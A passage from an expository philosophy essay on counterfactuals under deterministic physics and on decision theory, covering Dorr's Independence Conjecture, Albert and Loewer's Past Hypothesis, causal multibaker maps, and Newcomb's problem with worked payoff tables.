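| 0 | 50 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | No |
| 20 | 30 | about 10⁻⁹ | No |
| 39 | 11 | 0.0005 | No |
| 40 | 10 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 45 | 5 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 49 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The gap doubles at every step, as Lewis would expect, but an observer who could read only the first ten digits of x would see no difference until step 40. Steps 40 to 48 resemble the short transition that Lewis allows before a supposed event. Before step 0 the gap is smaller still, and it halves with each step further back, so in this system the differences do become negligible in the remote past. If the decision came at step 999 instead, we would change digit 1,000, and the initial gap would be about 10⁻³⁰¹.

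The toy system differs from real physics in three important ways. Its cut makes the map discontinuous where x is ½, so we have to use the digits rather than Dorr's proof to show that the histories stay close. After step 49 the changed digit moves into y, where the gap shrinks again, so the map is a poor model of a decision's lasting effects. Most importantly, every string of digits is a possible state of the toy system, so we could write in the decision we wanted, whereas nobody can look at the state of a brain and its surroundings and find the decimal place to change. Continuity guarantees that there are lawful worlds very close to ours, but not that the driver turns left in any of them.

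### Does any nearby history contain the left turn?

Dorr admits that a lawful left turn could in principle require a history that departed from ours long before the junction. He thinks this very unlikely because of the same sensitivity that worried Lewis. Since small differences grow quickly, the lawful worlds that stay within a small distance of ours until a second before the turn will be scattered over a much wider range of states a second later, and the faster the growth, the more varied those states will be. In a chaotic system, a small ball of states soon becomes a long, thin, branching strand. In classical mechanics the strand has the same volume as the ball, but its points are much further apart on average.

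But even a wide scatter could miss every left turn. To argue that it does not, Dorr proposes what he calls the Independence Conjecture. It concerns macrostates, the sets of exact states that agree on large-scale quantities such as the temperature, pressure and density of the gas in each small region. Take the present macrostate and let the probability of any set of states within it be that set's share of the volume. The conjecture is that large-scale facts about the past and the future are then approximately independent:

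P(past and future) ≈ P(past) · P(future)

Suppose that one in a thousand of the states in the driver's present macrostate lead to a left turn. According to the conjecture, the proportion is about the same among those states that also have our large-scale past. Leong needs only one state that has this past and leads to a left turn.

This reasoning works only if the approximation holds for proportions. States with our large-scale past make up a very small part of the present macrostate, so both sides of the formula are tiny and would be nearly equal in absolute terms even if none of those states led to a left turn. Dorr applies the conjecture to proportions, which makes it much stronger than it may seem from the formula.

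He illustrates the conjecture with the air in a seminar room. Air released from one corner spreads through the room. If we reversed the velocity of every molecule after it had spread, the air would gather in the corner again. So some states of evenly spread air lead to air in a corner. Reversing the velocities preserves volume in the space of possible states, so these states occupy more than zero volume. By the conjecture, some of these states also have a past that closely resembles ours.

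Similar reasoning suggests that the laws and the large-scale past allow a sudden gust to carry you off, or puffs of air to type *Hamlet* on a keyboard. Each new fluke requires particular values for only finitely many decimal places in the particles' initial positions and momenta, which leaves infinitely many free for the next. Dorr argues that if lawful worlds that resemble ours until now include even these events, we should be much more confident that they include ordinary ones.

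### How good is the evidence for the conjecture?

Dorr does not expect a proof soon, even for a toy model. The baker's map is an easy exception if we let the first ten digits of x define the macrostate. Each digit behaves like a separate toss of a fair coin, so past digits are exactly independent of future ones. We can't assume that real gases and brains have this property.

The evidence for these assumptions is indirect. Mathematicians often find that chaotic systems behave like random walks when described coarsely. Dorr also credits the philosopher of physics David Wallace with showing that physicists rely on such assumptions when they derive equations for large-scale quantities, such as the Boltzmann equation for gases, and many of these equations are extremely accurate.

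The equations' accuracy does not support the conjecture on its own. Wallace (2011), in *The Logic of the Past Hypothesis*, concludes that deriving irreversible large-scale behaviour from reversible laws also seems to require an assumption about the early universe. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, asks what justifies another part of these derivations, the coarse-graining that replaces exact states with less detailed descriptions. Dorr leaves open how much the equations' success shows. It may support only the claim that the actual microscopic dynamics behave as the conjecture requires, or it may also show that complex worlds with simple deterministic laws typically do. The narrower claim is enough for the driver, since her alternatives have to obey only the actual laws.

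### Roulette wheels and neurons

Most everyday suppositions do not need strange gusts of wind. Where a roulette ball lands is very sensitive to how the croupier spins the wheel and throws the ball. According to classical mechanics, the initial conditions within a small distance of any given one include some that lead to each number, in roughly the proportions that the odds suggest, as long as that distance is above some microscopic size. If the conjecture is true, the lawful worlds that stay very close to ours until the spin should also include some for each number.

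Dorr extends this to the brain. Scientists successfully model the firing of a neuron as a chance process, so he expects it to depend on initial conditions in the same way. He concludes that, for any medically possible pattern of firing, some lawful world approximately matches ours until a given time and then has that pattern in the first few seconds afterward.

For the driver, this would include the pattern of an ordinary decision to turn left as well as that of an involuntary twitch. A strong habit might make such worlds rarer without eliminating them. In one of these worlds, the initial state of the universe and the laws together entailed that she would turn left, yet nobody could have noticed anything different until she approached the junction. This is very close to the slightly different universe that Leong described in September 2019. The microscopic difference also serves as the background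 term U_T, provided it affects nothing else that her journey time depends on.

*Special-science counterfactuals* (2022) proposes a way to avoid the search for such worlds. The special sciences describe the world at a higher level than fundamental physics, and at that level it may be indeterministic even if the underlying physics is deterministic. A driver who thinks only about habits, roads and traffic might then find that her past leaves both turns open, without a miracle or a different history. That may be enough for her to make sense of her choice. But Leong's consistent alternative is a complete way things could have been, and if the underlying physics is deterministic, a complete world in which she turns left still differs microscopically from ours at every moment.

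Replacing classical physics with quantum mechanics does not remove the problem either. Holguín and Teitel point out that the many-worlds interpretation and Bohmian mechanics, a hidden-variable theory, are both deterministic.

### A comet over Washington

Some events cannot come about lawfully at short notice. Suppose that everyone in the line of succession to the US presidency was in Washington yesterday afternoon. It then seems true that if a big comet had hit the city, the country would have been left without a president. But all the big comets were far away. By chance, one could have sped up by ejecting matter, but only so much before none of it was left. In any lawful world where a big comet hit Washington yesterday, the comet must have left its actual course much earlier, perhaps weeks or years before.

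Astronomers would then probably have seen the comet coming and ordered an evacuation, and the country would still have a president. Dorr thinks we could accept this and conclude that our original judgment was wrong, because a method that is reliable in ordinary cases failed in an unusual one. Alternatively, we could hold the approximate history of the Earth fixed and let the comet's history vary. In some lawful worlds, odd arrangements of air molecules deflect the comet's light whenever an astronomer looks. In others, odd firing patterns in the astronomers' brains prevent them from noticing it.

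A comet is a harder case than most decisions, because an agent's choice can begin to differ within her own brain. But the example shows that how long a lawful change takes depends on what we suppose. If the driver asks what would have happened had she been driving a car she never bought, the alternative history must diverge from the actual one at least as early as the purchase. She must then check whether buying the car would have affected anything else she cares about.

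### Approximately the same in what respects?

Dorr lets the required kind of match vary with context, since he holds the Earth's history fixed but not the comet's. Sometimes the match has to include microscopic facts. For example, a physicist might say that if she had aimed her electron microscope a tenth of a degree further to the left, the image of a certain gold atom would have appeared in the centre of the screen. Whether she is right depends on where the atom was, so a match in temperatures and pressures is not enough. In such cases, Dorr adds the exact positions of the relevant atoms to the facts we hold fixed. This leaves fewer worlds, but he sees every reason to expect that some of them still contain the supposed event.

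No such standard can preserve the answer to every question about the past. For example, we can ask whether the state of the universe a million years ago, together with a certain law, entailed that the driver would turn right today. If the law is true and deterministic, and would still have been true had she turned left, then the answer is yes but would have been no had she turned left. This difference is harmless only if nothing she cares about depends on the answer.

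The flexible standard helps Dorr defend ordinary counterfactuals, since he can let our ordinary judgments guide what we hold fixed. It helps Leong less, because he wants to *justify* an intervention, and his argument would become circular again if he chose the standard to match the intervention's answer.

### From existence to use

The lawful world that matches ours for longest may be the wrong one for evaluating a counterfactual. Suppose Fred tells Mary over the phone that he would hug her if he were with her. In some lawful worlds, a freak gust carries him to her within moments. These worlds match ours for longer than any in which he travels normally, but in them he would arrive too bewildered or terrified to want to hug her. Dorr prefers an earlier and less spectacular divergence, and also lets us hold fixed what Mary had just said to make Fred want to hug her, while the rest of that day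 may vary.

Holguín and Teitel go further and argue that we often ignore lawful worlds even when we know they exist. Their example comes from Randall Munroe, who writes scientific answers to absurd questions. Asked what would happen if someone tried to hit a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, Munroe supposes that the ball reaches that speed by magic as it leaves the pitcher's hand, and then applies ordinary physics. He concludes that an explosion would level everything within about a mile. Readers naturally follow Munroe in imagining the magic, even though a sufficiently unlikely arrangement of particles could accelerate the ball without breaking any law.

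In other contexts people set aside much more of physics. Someone who can throw a ball at 40 miles per hour might say that a ball she threw from New York towards Los Angeles would take about 70 hours to get there, which ignores gravity and air resistance. Holguín and Teitel conclude that people do not always hold the laws fixed when they evaluate counterfactuals, and do not always hold the past fixed either.

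Leong could accept this as an account of ordinary speech. His argument depends on what a person needs to know to weigh an option, and she may have no use for a world where balls aren't subject to gravity. But he then needs an independent defence of his first premise, that she should want to know what could have happened. Dorr's physics makes it plausible that suitable lawful worlds exist, but it doesn't give her a reason to consider them.

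She also has to choose among the lawful worlds. In the string of digits, digit 51 could represent a coin that lands just after her decision and is causally independent of it. Among the strings that match the actual one up to digit 49 and have a 0 as digit 50, the coin lands heads in half by volume. If her evidence makes her 90% confident of heads, an intervention on her decision leaves her confidence at 90%, and so does changing digit 50 alone. Averaging over all these strings by volume lowers it to 50%. Every one of them obeys the rule and closely matches the actual history until just before the decision, so she needs some further reason to keep the coin as it was.

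## Why would the difference spread into the future and not the past?

The alternative histories in the string of digits all came from changing a digit of x, which the map had not yet brought to the front. The digits of y have already been there. If we change digit 50 of y at step 0, the present state again moves by only about 10⁻¹⁵, but the two histories differ visibly around step −50 and grow more alike after that. The rule gives no reason to prefer either kind of change. As Ebtekar points out, running the baker's map backwards has the same effect as swapping x and y, running it forwards and swapping them back.

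Loewer's *Counterfactuals and the second law* says that most serious candidates for the fundamental laws of motion allow the reverse of any sequence of events they allow. Suppose we change the driver's present state just enough to make her turn left, and keep the rest of the present as it is. The laws then imply a different past as well as a different future, and they don't guarantee that the past differs only microscopically. Leong's second premise requires the change to affect the driver's journey time without affecting anything earlier that she cares about. The arrows in the causal model ensure this, but the modeller drew them already believing that turns affect arrival times and not habits.

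### An egg that nobody cracked

Lewis tried to derive the asymmetry from his ranking of worlds, which does not mention past or future. He claimed that a small miracle can make a world diverge from ours, but that only a large one could make a different world converge with ours, because it would have to fake many traces of our past. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) that a small miracle is often enough for convergence too.

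At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. To find a world where she doesn't crack it, we can insert a miracle just before 8:00, such as a few extra neurons firing, so that she puts the egg back in the refrigerator. But we can also keep everything after 8:05 as it is, make a change at 8:05, and run the laws backwards to see what past results. Elga's argument concerns this second method, and assumes Newtonian laws for simplicity:

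1. Take the state at 8:05 and reverse the velocity of every particle. The egg now uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge to throw it back up into its shell.
2. Among the states that look like this one on a large scale, very few have such a future. They form tiny specks and thin strands scattered among the rest, so almost every state close to the reversed one has an ordinary future, in which the egg sits in the pan and cools.
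3. Some of these close states differ from it only in the positions of a few molecules in the pan. Those molecules disturb their neighbours, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form.
4. Reverse the velocities again. The result differs from the actual state at 8:05 by a few molecules, but its past is one in which nobody cracked the egg.

In that past, the egg began long ago as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan, gradually became fresher, and warmed up just before 8:05. Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has a video of her doing so, but both records are false and formed through similar reversed processes. Lewis had assumed that a world without the cracking would contain no traces of it until the miracle produced them. This world matches ours perfectly after 8:05 and breaks our laws in only one small place, so his criteria do not rank it below the one where the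 egg goes back in the refrigerator.

Elga presents the third step as a plausible empirical claim and does not prove it. The step depends on strong interactions between the parts of the system, which occur when milk mixes into coffee or a glass shatters. Many ordinary events involve such processes, so the problem is not limited to eggs.

### A special beginning

David Albert, a philosopher of physics, and Barry Loewer try to explain the asymmetry by how the universe began. *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (Loew 2017) criticises Albert's account but calls it the most influential explanation of why the future depends on the present in a way that the past does not.

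The account starts from entropy, which measures how many microscopic states share a system's macrostate. Consider an ice cube in a pail of warm water. In almost all the microscopic states that fit this description, the ice will melt, which explains why entropy rises. But since the laws are symmetric, the same calculation applied to the past implies that the ice almost certainly formed by itself out of lukewarm water. To avoid this absurd result, Albert and Loewer add two assumptions to the laws of motion:

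- The Past Hypothesis: the universe began in a certain macrostate of very low entropy.
- A probability postulate: all the microscopic states compatible with that beginning are equally likely, as measured by volume.

Loewer counts both as laws because adding them makes a description of the world much more informative and only slightly more complicated. Together they make histories branch mostly towards the future. The present macrostate may leave it open whether it will rain tomorrow, but it usually leaves much less open about yesterday.

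This is because the present contains records of the past. A footprint on a beach is a record of someone walking there, but only if the sand was soft and damp beforehand. Albert calls this kind of earlier state a ready condition, and thinks the Past Hypothesis supplies one for the universe as a whole. The Past Hypothesis does not ensure that any particular record exists, but without it the footprint would more probably be a chance fluctuation, as the ice cube would be, than a mark left by someone walking.

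To value an option, Loewer holds the present macrostate *M* fixed and varies the decision *D*, which he takes to be an event in the brain too small to show up in *M*:

"If I were to decide D, the probability of B would be x" is true if P(B | M and D) = x

Here *P* already incorporates the laws, the Past Hypothesis and the probability postulate. The driver compares the microscopic states in which she decides to turn left with those in which she decides to turn right, while the roads, the cars and the clutter on her back seat stay the same. Because the records of her past are part of *M*, her decision makes almost no difference to the probability of any past event they record. Her later journey does depend on her decision, because small differences in a brain can produce large differences in how a body moves.

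Every history in this calculation obeys the laws, so Loewer has in effect given Leong a way of averaging over consistent alternatives. The driver can also use it without knowing any statistical mechanics. Someone who knows that fresh snow will probably melt by evening in warm weather already knows such a probability roughly. In Loewer's view, these conditionals matter because people whose beliefs are close to the probabilities are more likely to get what they want.

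Loewer's formula uses ordinary conditional probability, as EDT does, and doesn't delete any equations. It can still give CDT's advice in the smoking case, which Loewer doesn't discuss. If the lesion is large enough to count as part of *M*, the smoker can evaluate each option under every macrostate she thinks possible and average the results, weighting each by her current confidence in that macrostate. Physics determines which facts her decision doesn't affect, but not whether she should average in this way or treat her decision as evidence about *M*, so an advocate of EDT doesn't have to accept the result.

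The method also gives no answer for a decision that *M* rules out. *M* would rule out a left turn, for example, if the driver's habit were visible in the large-scale state of her brain and strong enough to determine her turn. Loewer supposes that all available decisions are equally likely given *M*, and that a person directly controls which one she makes, though he allows that this may be a fiction. The formula requires only that each decision have a nonzero probability given *M*.

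Lewis could deal with the egg by adding the Past Hypothesis to his laws, because the world where it un-rots begins in a state of high entropy. But Loewer suspects that in a few worlds that begin in a state of low entropy, Nixon presses the button without leaving any records, and a second small miracle restores a perfect match with our world. Such worlds are extremely improbable, so they have almost no weight in Loewer's calculation. Lewis, however, ranks worlds by closeness, not probability, so even one would make it false that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war.

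Small changes are much less disruptive in a world with rising entropy than in its time reverse, as Williams (2022) explains in *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal*. Rising entropy requires a low-entropy starting macrostate, but almost any microscopic state within it will do, and small changes to the laws make little difference. Falling entropy requires an exact microscopic state tuned to the exact laws, and moving a few particles ruins that tuning. Williams argues that if causal claims imply something about how effects would respond to local changes in their causes, a time-reversed world contains no causal relations. By contrast, Huw Price thinks causation there would run in the opposite direction, and Matt Farr thinks it would run the same way as here. Williams ultimately prefers to withhold judgment, because our causal concepts developed in a very different kind of world.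 Changing one thing and seeing what follows may therefore be a useful method because of a contingent feature of our history.

### Atlantis

On Albert and Loewer's account, the past stays fixed only to the extent that the present records it. Suppose Atlantis existed and sank without leaving any large-scale trace. Its existence is then very improbable given the present macrostate, and remains so if we add that I raise my arm. So on this account, if I had raised my arm, Atlantis would probably never have existed.

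Loewer replies that raising my arm would not have changed the probability of Atlantis, which is equally low if I keep my arm down. This is enough for most decisions. Even if I want Atlantis to have existed, I have no reason to prefer either option. But the account still has the strange implication that Atlantis, which did exist, probably wouldn't have existed if I had raised my arm.

The problem extends beyond lost cities. An ant may have crossed the driver's road a thousand years ago and left no trace. Stradis (2023), in *Backward causation harder than it looks*, argues that if there are countless unrecorded events like this, Albert's account makes backward causation common. Stradis proposes that records survive even when they seem to vanish, so very few past events are really unrecorded. This would rescue the account from most such cases, but only by relying on records that nobody can find.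 If these records survive only in microscopic details, they do not belong to a macrostate as Loewer describes it.

If determinism is true, Loewer's account implies that the past would certainly have been different in some microscopic respect had the driver turned left. He denies that this gives her control over the past. On his view, she can control a particular fact by deciding only if it is correlated with her decision and she has good reason to believe that it is. He finds it immensely implausible that any microscopic fact about the past meets even the first condition.

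Dorr avoids the Atlantis problem by holding the approximate past fixed directly, whether or not anything records it. Atlantis then exists in every world we consider. If the Independence Conjecture is true, adding Atlantis to the facts we hold fixed changes forecasts little, including the probability that the driver arrives on time.

Loewer complains that another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, put the asymmetry in "by hand" by requiring imagined histories to match ours until shortly before the supposed event. The same complaint applies to Dorr, who doesn't explain why we should hold the approximate past fixed and let the future vary rather than the reverse. Dorr could answer that he is describing how people evaluate counterfactuals, and they do hold history fixed. He also suggests that the direction of causation may depend on large-scale patterns, in which case the microscopic differences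 in his imagined pasts need not amount to backward causation. Those patterns would still need explaining, and Leong, who wants to justify a method of choosing, needs that explanation more than Dorr does.

### Reversible rules with one-way causes

A low-entropy beginning may also be too weak an assumption. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, object that some arguments from a typical initial state can be applied only once. We can conclude from these arguments that entropy will not fall below its starting value, but later states are no longer typical, so we have no reason to expect further increases. We need the large-scale changes to keep following the same statistical rules long after the start.

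In 2024 the same two authors introduced causal multibaker maps, toy systems for which they could prove this. Each system has a large-scale state and an endless string of hidden digits, as in the baker's map. At each event, one system's string shifts by one place and brings up a fresh digit. A reversible rule then changes the large-scale state, depending on that digit and on the states of any systems that influence the event. The only randomness is in the starting state, where the hidden digits are independent of one another and of the large-scale states, and each digit is equally likely to take any value. The coarse-graining ignores the hidden digits.

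One of their examples has a walker and a memory. The walker's position is a whole number. At each of its two steps, a fresh digit moves it up by one, down by one or not at all. Between the steps, the memory copies the walker's position. The table shows a run that starts at 5, and its last column shows what happens if we change the second digit from +1 to −1 at the start of the run.

| Time | Event | Walker | Memory | Walker, with the second digit changed |
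|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | First digit (+1) moves the walker | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | Memory copies the position | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | Second digit moves the walker | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The changed history obeys the rules throughout. Its large-scale past is exactly the same until the last step, although a hidden digit was different from the start. If we treat that step as a decision, the changed history is the kind of consistent alternative that Leong wants. Each digit is used at only one event, so when an event changes a single system, the digit used there meets the first condition of the proof of exact agreement. Changing the digit therefore gives the same large-scale result as intervening on the step, provided some value of the digit produces the other choice. The two authors do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their construction.

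If we play the original history backwards with the digits hidden, the walker moves from 7 to 6, which happens to be the number in the memory, although the two are not interacting. The memory then wipes itself clean. These apparent coincidences occur because the hidden digits are now correlated with the large-scale states. If we gave the digits fresh random values at time 3 and ran the rules backwards from there, the walker would match the memory only by luck. So the time at which the digits are independent determines the direction of causation, which points away from that time. If we put that time in the middle of a history, causes would eventually run outwards from it in both directions.

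The main result is that the large-scale states satisfy the causal Markov condition for a network whose arrows lead away from the initial time. The forward probabilities at each event depend only on that event's own rule, whereas the backward probabilities generally depend on other events and on how the system began. This matters for interventions because they change one mechanism and leave the others alone. Conversely, one can construct a reversible map that produces any given network, provided that the network's probabilities are multiples of 1/*m* for some whole number *m* and that the probabilities of reaching any given state add up to 1.

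They treat an intervention as a model of an outside influence on part of the universe. They do not conclude that one can intervene on the whole universe, because that would mean changing its dynamics, and nothing outside it could do so. If we leave the walker out of the model, the number that reaches the memory comes from outside the model, and each number that might have reached it corresponds to an intervention. This account fits a passenger who seizes the wheel better than it fits the driver's own deliberation. It can cover the driver's decision if the hidden digit behind that decision counts as an outside influence on a model that contains only habits, roads and traffic.

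Real outside influences are also less precise than the *do* operator. In *Classical and Quantum Causal Interventions*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2018) analyse a physical intervention as a measurement followed by an action that depends on the result. To stop a moving particle, for example, an experimenter has to measure its speed and then apply the right force. Many starting states lead to the same final state, so she can't recover the original state unless she keeps the measurement result. They argue that the laws of thermodynamics make a perfect intervention impossible, even in classical physics. Deleting an equation, as the *do* operator does, is at best an idealized description of a physical intervention.

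### From toy systems to real agents

Albert and Loewer start from low entropy and try to recover the direction of causation. The multibaker papers instead treat causal structure as more basic. One reason is that the second law of thermodynamics allows two systems that never interact to become correlated, as long as their separate entropies rise enough to compensate, whereas the causal structure of the maps rules this out. A causal decision theorist needs the stronger result, because if her decision could become correlated with the traffic without any interaction, a lawful world with a different decision might easily have different traffic.

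However, the proofs cover only the toy systems, so they support no definite conclusions about the real universe. The maps produce independent digits by a convenient shift. Chaos or quantum effects might produce similar independence in real systems, but Ebtekar and Hutter say it is an open problem when a coarse-grained description follows such rules even approximately. It remains a conjecture that the driver's brain contains a hidden variable that affects only her turn.

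Aram Ebtekar later sketched why natural selection might favour agents who reason with interventions. In the simplest case, a creature's genes make it do either A or B, and selection favours whichever act brings the greater reward. In a more complex environment, genes can't encode the best act for every situation, so a successful creature might imagine being an agent that does A, then one that does B, and do whichever has the better result. It can't choose which kind of agent it is, but its deterministic procedure still compares the two and produces an act. In this sketch, the imagined alternatives correspond to rivals who face the same situation but follow a different procedure.

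These rivals are consistent alternatives in Leong's sense, since an agent who does B was always going to do B. The comparison is fair only if their situations are otherwise alike. In the lesion example, a gene for smoking would spread if its carriers had the lesion no more often than anyone else, because smoking brings each of them an extra 10. If the gene also caused the lesion, the resulting cancer would count against its spread, even though smoking is harmless. So selection favors agents who follow CDT if, much as before, whatever makes them choose differently affects nothing else that matters. Even then, selection explains why creatures might reason this way but does not give us a reason to think them rational. Ebtekar does not claim that CDT always does best, and accepts that selection may work against agents who use it where they often face Newcomb's problem.

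## What happens when a predictor depends on the same facts as the decision?

Leong uses Newcomb's problem as an example where the intervention fails, because a different choice requires a different past self and so a different prediction. If the agent is about to take both boxes, then in the consistent alternative where she takes only the opaque box, she finds $1,000,000 in it.

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong argues that causal decision theorists hold the prediction fixed because they think an agent can literally change her decision, when she will only ever make one. He suggests saying "shift counterfactuals" instead of "change a decision" when clear thinking is important. The prediction can then differ without backward causation, because the agent is comparing two histories that already differed when the predictor filled the box. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) gives a similar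 reading of a one-boxer's claim that the box would have been empty if she had taken both. It means that in the closest world where she takes both boxes, the predictor expected her to. This can be true without backward causation if the choice and the prediction have a common cause.

Leong reaches his verdict from the standpoint of an outside observer looking for the agent with the highest payoff. The payoff depends only on the agent's final decision, and agents who take one box get more. The comparison is straightforward if the predictor never makes a mistake, but if it is right only 99% of the time, the result depends on where its mistakes come from.

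### Two predictors with the same record

Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to take one box and half are disposed to take both. There are at least two ways for a predictor to be right about 99% of them:

- The slip model: the predictor reads every disposition perfectly, but one agent in a hundred departs from her disposition because of a private slip that affects nothing else.
- The misreading model: every agent follows her disposition, but the predictor misreads one in a hundred.

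This comparison of the models is original, though parts of it have precedents. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) attribute all errors to the predictor and add that their results would still hold if the link between disposition and act were also imperfect. That is true for the theories they compare, but not for a justification that relies on consistent alternatives.

Let D be the disposition, F the forecast and A the act, each equal to 1 for one box and 0 for both. The equations are:

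| | Slip model | Misreading model |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | D = U_D | D = U_D |
| Forecast | F = D | F = \|D − U_F\| |
| Act | A = \|D − U_A\| | A = D |
| Payoff | 1,000,000F + 1,000(1 − A) | 1,000,000F + 1,000(1 − A) |

U_D is 1 for half the agents. U_A and U_F are each 1 for one agent in a hundred, independently of her disposition. In the slip model, U_A appears only in the equation for the act, and changing it always changes the act, so the model meets both conditions for exact agreement with an intervention.

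| Disposition | Slips? | Share of agents | Takes | Payoff | Payoff if only the slip changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | No | 49.5% | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | Yes | 0.5% | Both | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both | No | 49.5% | Both | $1,000 | $0 |
| Both | Yes | 0.5% | One box | $0 | $1,000 |

The prediction stays the same in every row, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. An agent who does not know her disposition gives the box a 50% chance of being full. Taking one box is then worth $500,000 and taking both $501,000, as CDT implies.

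In the misreading model, the act has no background term of its own, so the agent always follows her disposition. Her act can consistently change only if her disposition changes, which usually changes the prediction too.

| Disposition | Misread? | Share of agents | Takes | Payoff | Payoff if only the disposition changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | No | 49.5% | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
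| One box | Yes | 0.5% | One box | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Both | No | 49.5% | Both | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Yes | 0.5% | Both | $1,001,000 | $0 |

Averaged over all the agents, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. EDT gives these values both here and in the slip model, because in both models the box is full for 99% of those who take one box and 1% of those who take both. CDT's values also do not differ between the models, since an intervention on the act never changes the forecast.

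The source of the errors therefore makes no difference to either theory's advice, but it determines whether a consistent alternative can support CDT's advice. Nobody could discover the source from the predictor's record, because in both models the predictor correctly forecasts one-boxing for 49.5% of agents and two-boxing for another 49.5%, and the remaining 1% are split equally between the two possible errors. To tell the models apart, someone would have to find out how the predictor works and what produces the choice.

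### Which difference should the agent imagine?

The slip model also allows a change of disposition. An agent who was going to take one box could instead have been disposed to take both, and the predictor would have noticed. If we change only dispositions in this model, the values are again $990,000 and $11,000.

| Method | Slip model: one box / both | Misreading model: one box / both |
|---|---|---|
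| Intervene on the act (CDT) | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| Condition on the act (EDT) | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| Change only the slip | $500,000 / $501,000 | Not available |
| Change only the disposition | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |

So an agent in the slip model needs a rule for choosing between two sets of consistent worlds. Giving a little weight to each would not be a safe compromise. If she gives weight *w* to the values from changing the disposition and 1 − *w* to those from changing the slip, one-boxing is better whenever

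979,000w > 1,000(1 − w)

which is true if *w* is greater than about 1/980. To support CDT's advice, she has to ignore changes of disposition almost completely.

The misreading model raises a different difficulty. Suppose an agent is disposed to take one box and the predictor reads her correctly. If we change her disposition and also suppose that the predictor misreads her, she takes both boxes and finds the million still there. This world satisfies every equation in the model and matches the result of the intervention. Leong's second premise requires only a consistent alternative in which nothing else that matters is different, so the premise, read literally, is true even here.

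Leong could exclude this world by forbidding changes that don't help produce the new choice. The predictor's error doesn't help produce it, just as heavy traffic would not have helped make the driver turn left. A causal decision theorist could reply that this extra change keeps the prediction fixed, and that she wants it fixed because she cannot influence it. But that reason comes from CDT, not from the requirement that counterfactual worlds be consistent.

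Whether the slip is the right thing to change depends partly on what kind of event it is. A muscle spasm has little to do with what the agent is deciding, an objection Schwarz raised about electromagnetic fluctuations. But if the slip is a new thought that occurs to her after the predictor has left, and that no earlier examination could have revealed, it is part of her deliberation, and a world where she has that thought is a natural one to consider.

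Fresh thoughts of this kind would matter most with the predictors that people could actually build. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes one that sorts people into categories, such as those with a college education and high blood pressure, and uses the past choices of each category. It would not need to be very accurate to divide the two theories. If it is right with probability *R* about both kinds of choice, EDT recommends one box when

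R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which means whenever *R* is above 0.5005. Neal argues on causal grounds that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. Consistent alternatives can support the same advice, since a college graduate with high blood pressure could have chosen differently without a different education or blood pressure, and the prediction depends only on those.

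Neal has another example that resembles the slip model. Participants choose at random, half of them taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a participant who knows her probability is 0.8 can infer that the box is full, whatever she then does. Similarly, an agent in the slip model who knows her own disposition knows what is in the box, so even under EDT she should take both. The expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000 apply only while she doesn't know her disposition, much as the smoker should abstain under EDT only while she doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

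Sjölander also makes the result depend on what the predictor responds to, but asks which theory a policymaker should teach to a whole population. The earlier result in favour of CDT assumed that following a theory affects people's payoffs only through their acts. A predictor may violate this assumption by picking up signs of the theory itself in someone's eye movements or neural activity. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching everyone CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast. If EDT leads people to take one box, CDT does better when

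Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, teaching people a theory doesn't change the forecasts, so Δ is 0 and people taught CDT earn $1,000 more than people taught EDT. If the theory completely determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and people taught EDT earn far more. In both cases, people's choices can be strongly correlated with the forecasts.

### Two identical agents

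There are no errors at all in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents who run the same program on the same inputs. They choose in separate rooms, and neither can affect the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give them these payoffs:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the other agent's choice replaces the forecast. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argues that this resemblance is no coincidence, because an excellent way to predict whether someone will take the extra thousand is to put a replica of him in the same predicament and see what it does. It doesn't matter whether the replica chooses before, during or after his own choice.

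Both agents' acts equal the program's output, C, so in every consistent world they both cooperate or both defect. An agent applying CDT imagines changing her own act while the other's stays the same. In half the cases she considers, this yields $1,001,000 or $0, and neither payoff occurs in any consistent world. In the misreading model we could preserve the forecast by adding an error, but these agents have no second background term to change, so Leong's second premise is false however generously we read it.

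In *Can you control the past?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an agent who is 99% confident that her copy will defect. Under CDT, the expected value of defecting is $11,000 and that of cooperating is $10,000, so she defects. Yet if she cooperated, her copy would too, and she would receive $1,000,000. Carlsmith objects that she should expect neither the $11,000 nor the $10,000. To show how closely the two are connected, he imagines offering her ten million dollars to write something on her whiteboard that her copy does not write on its own, which she will fail to do however hard she tries.

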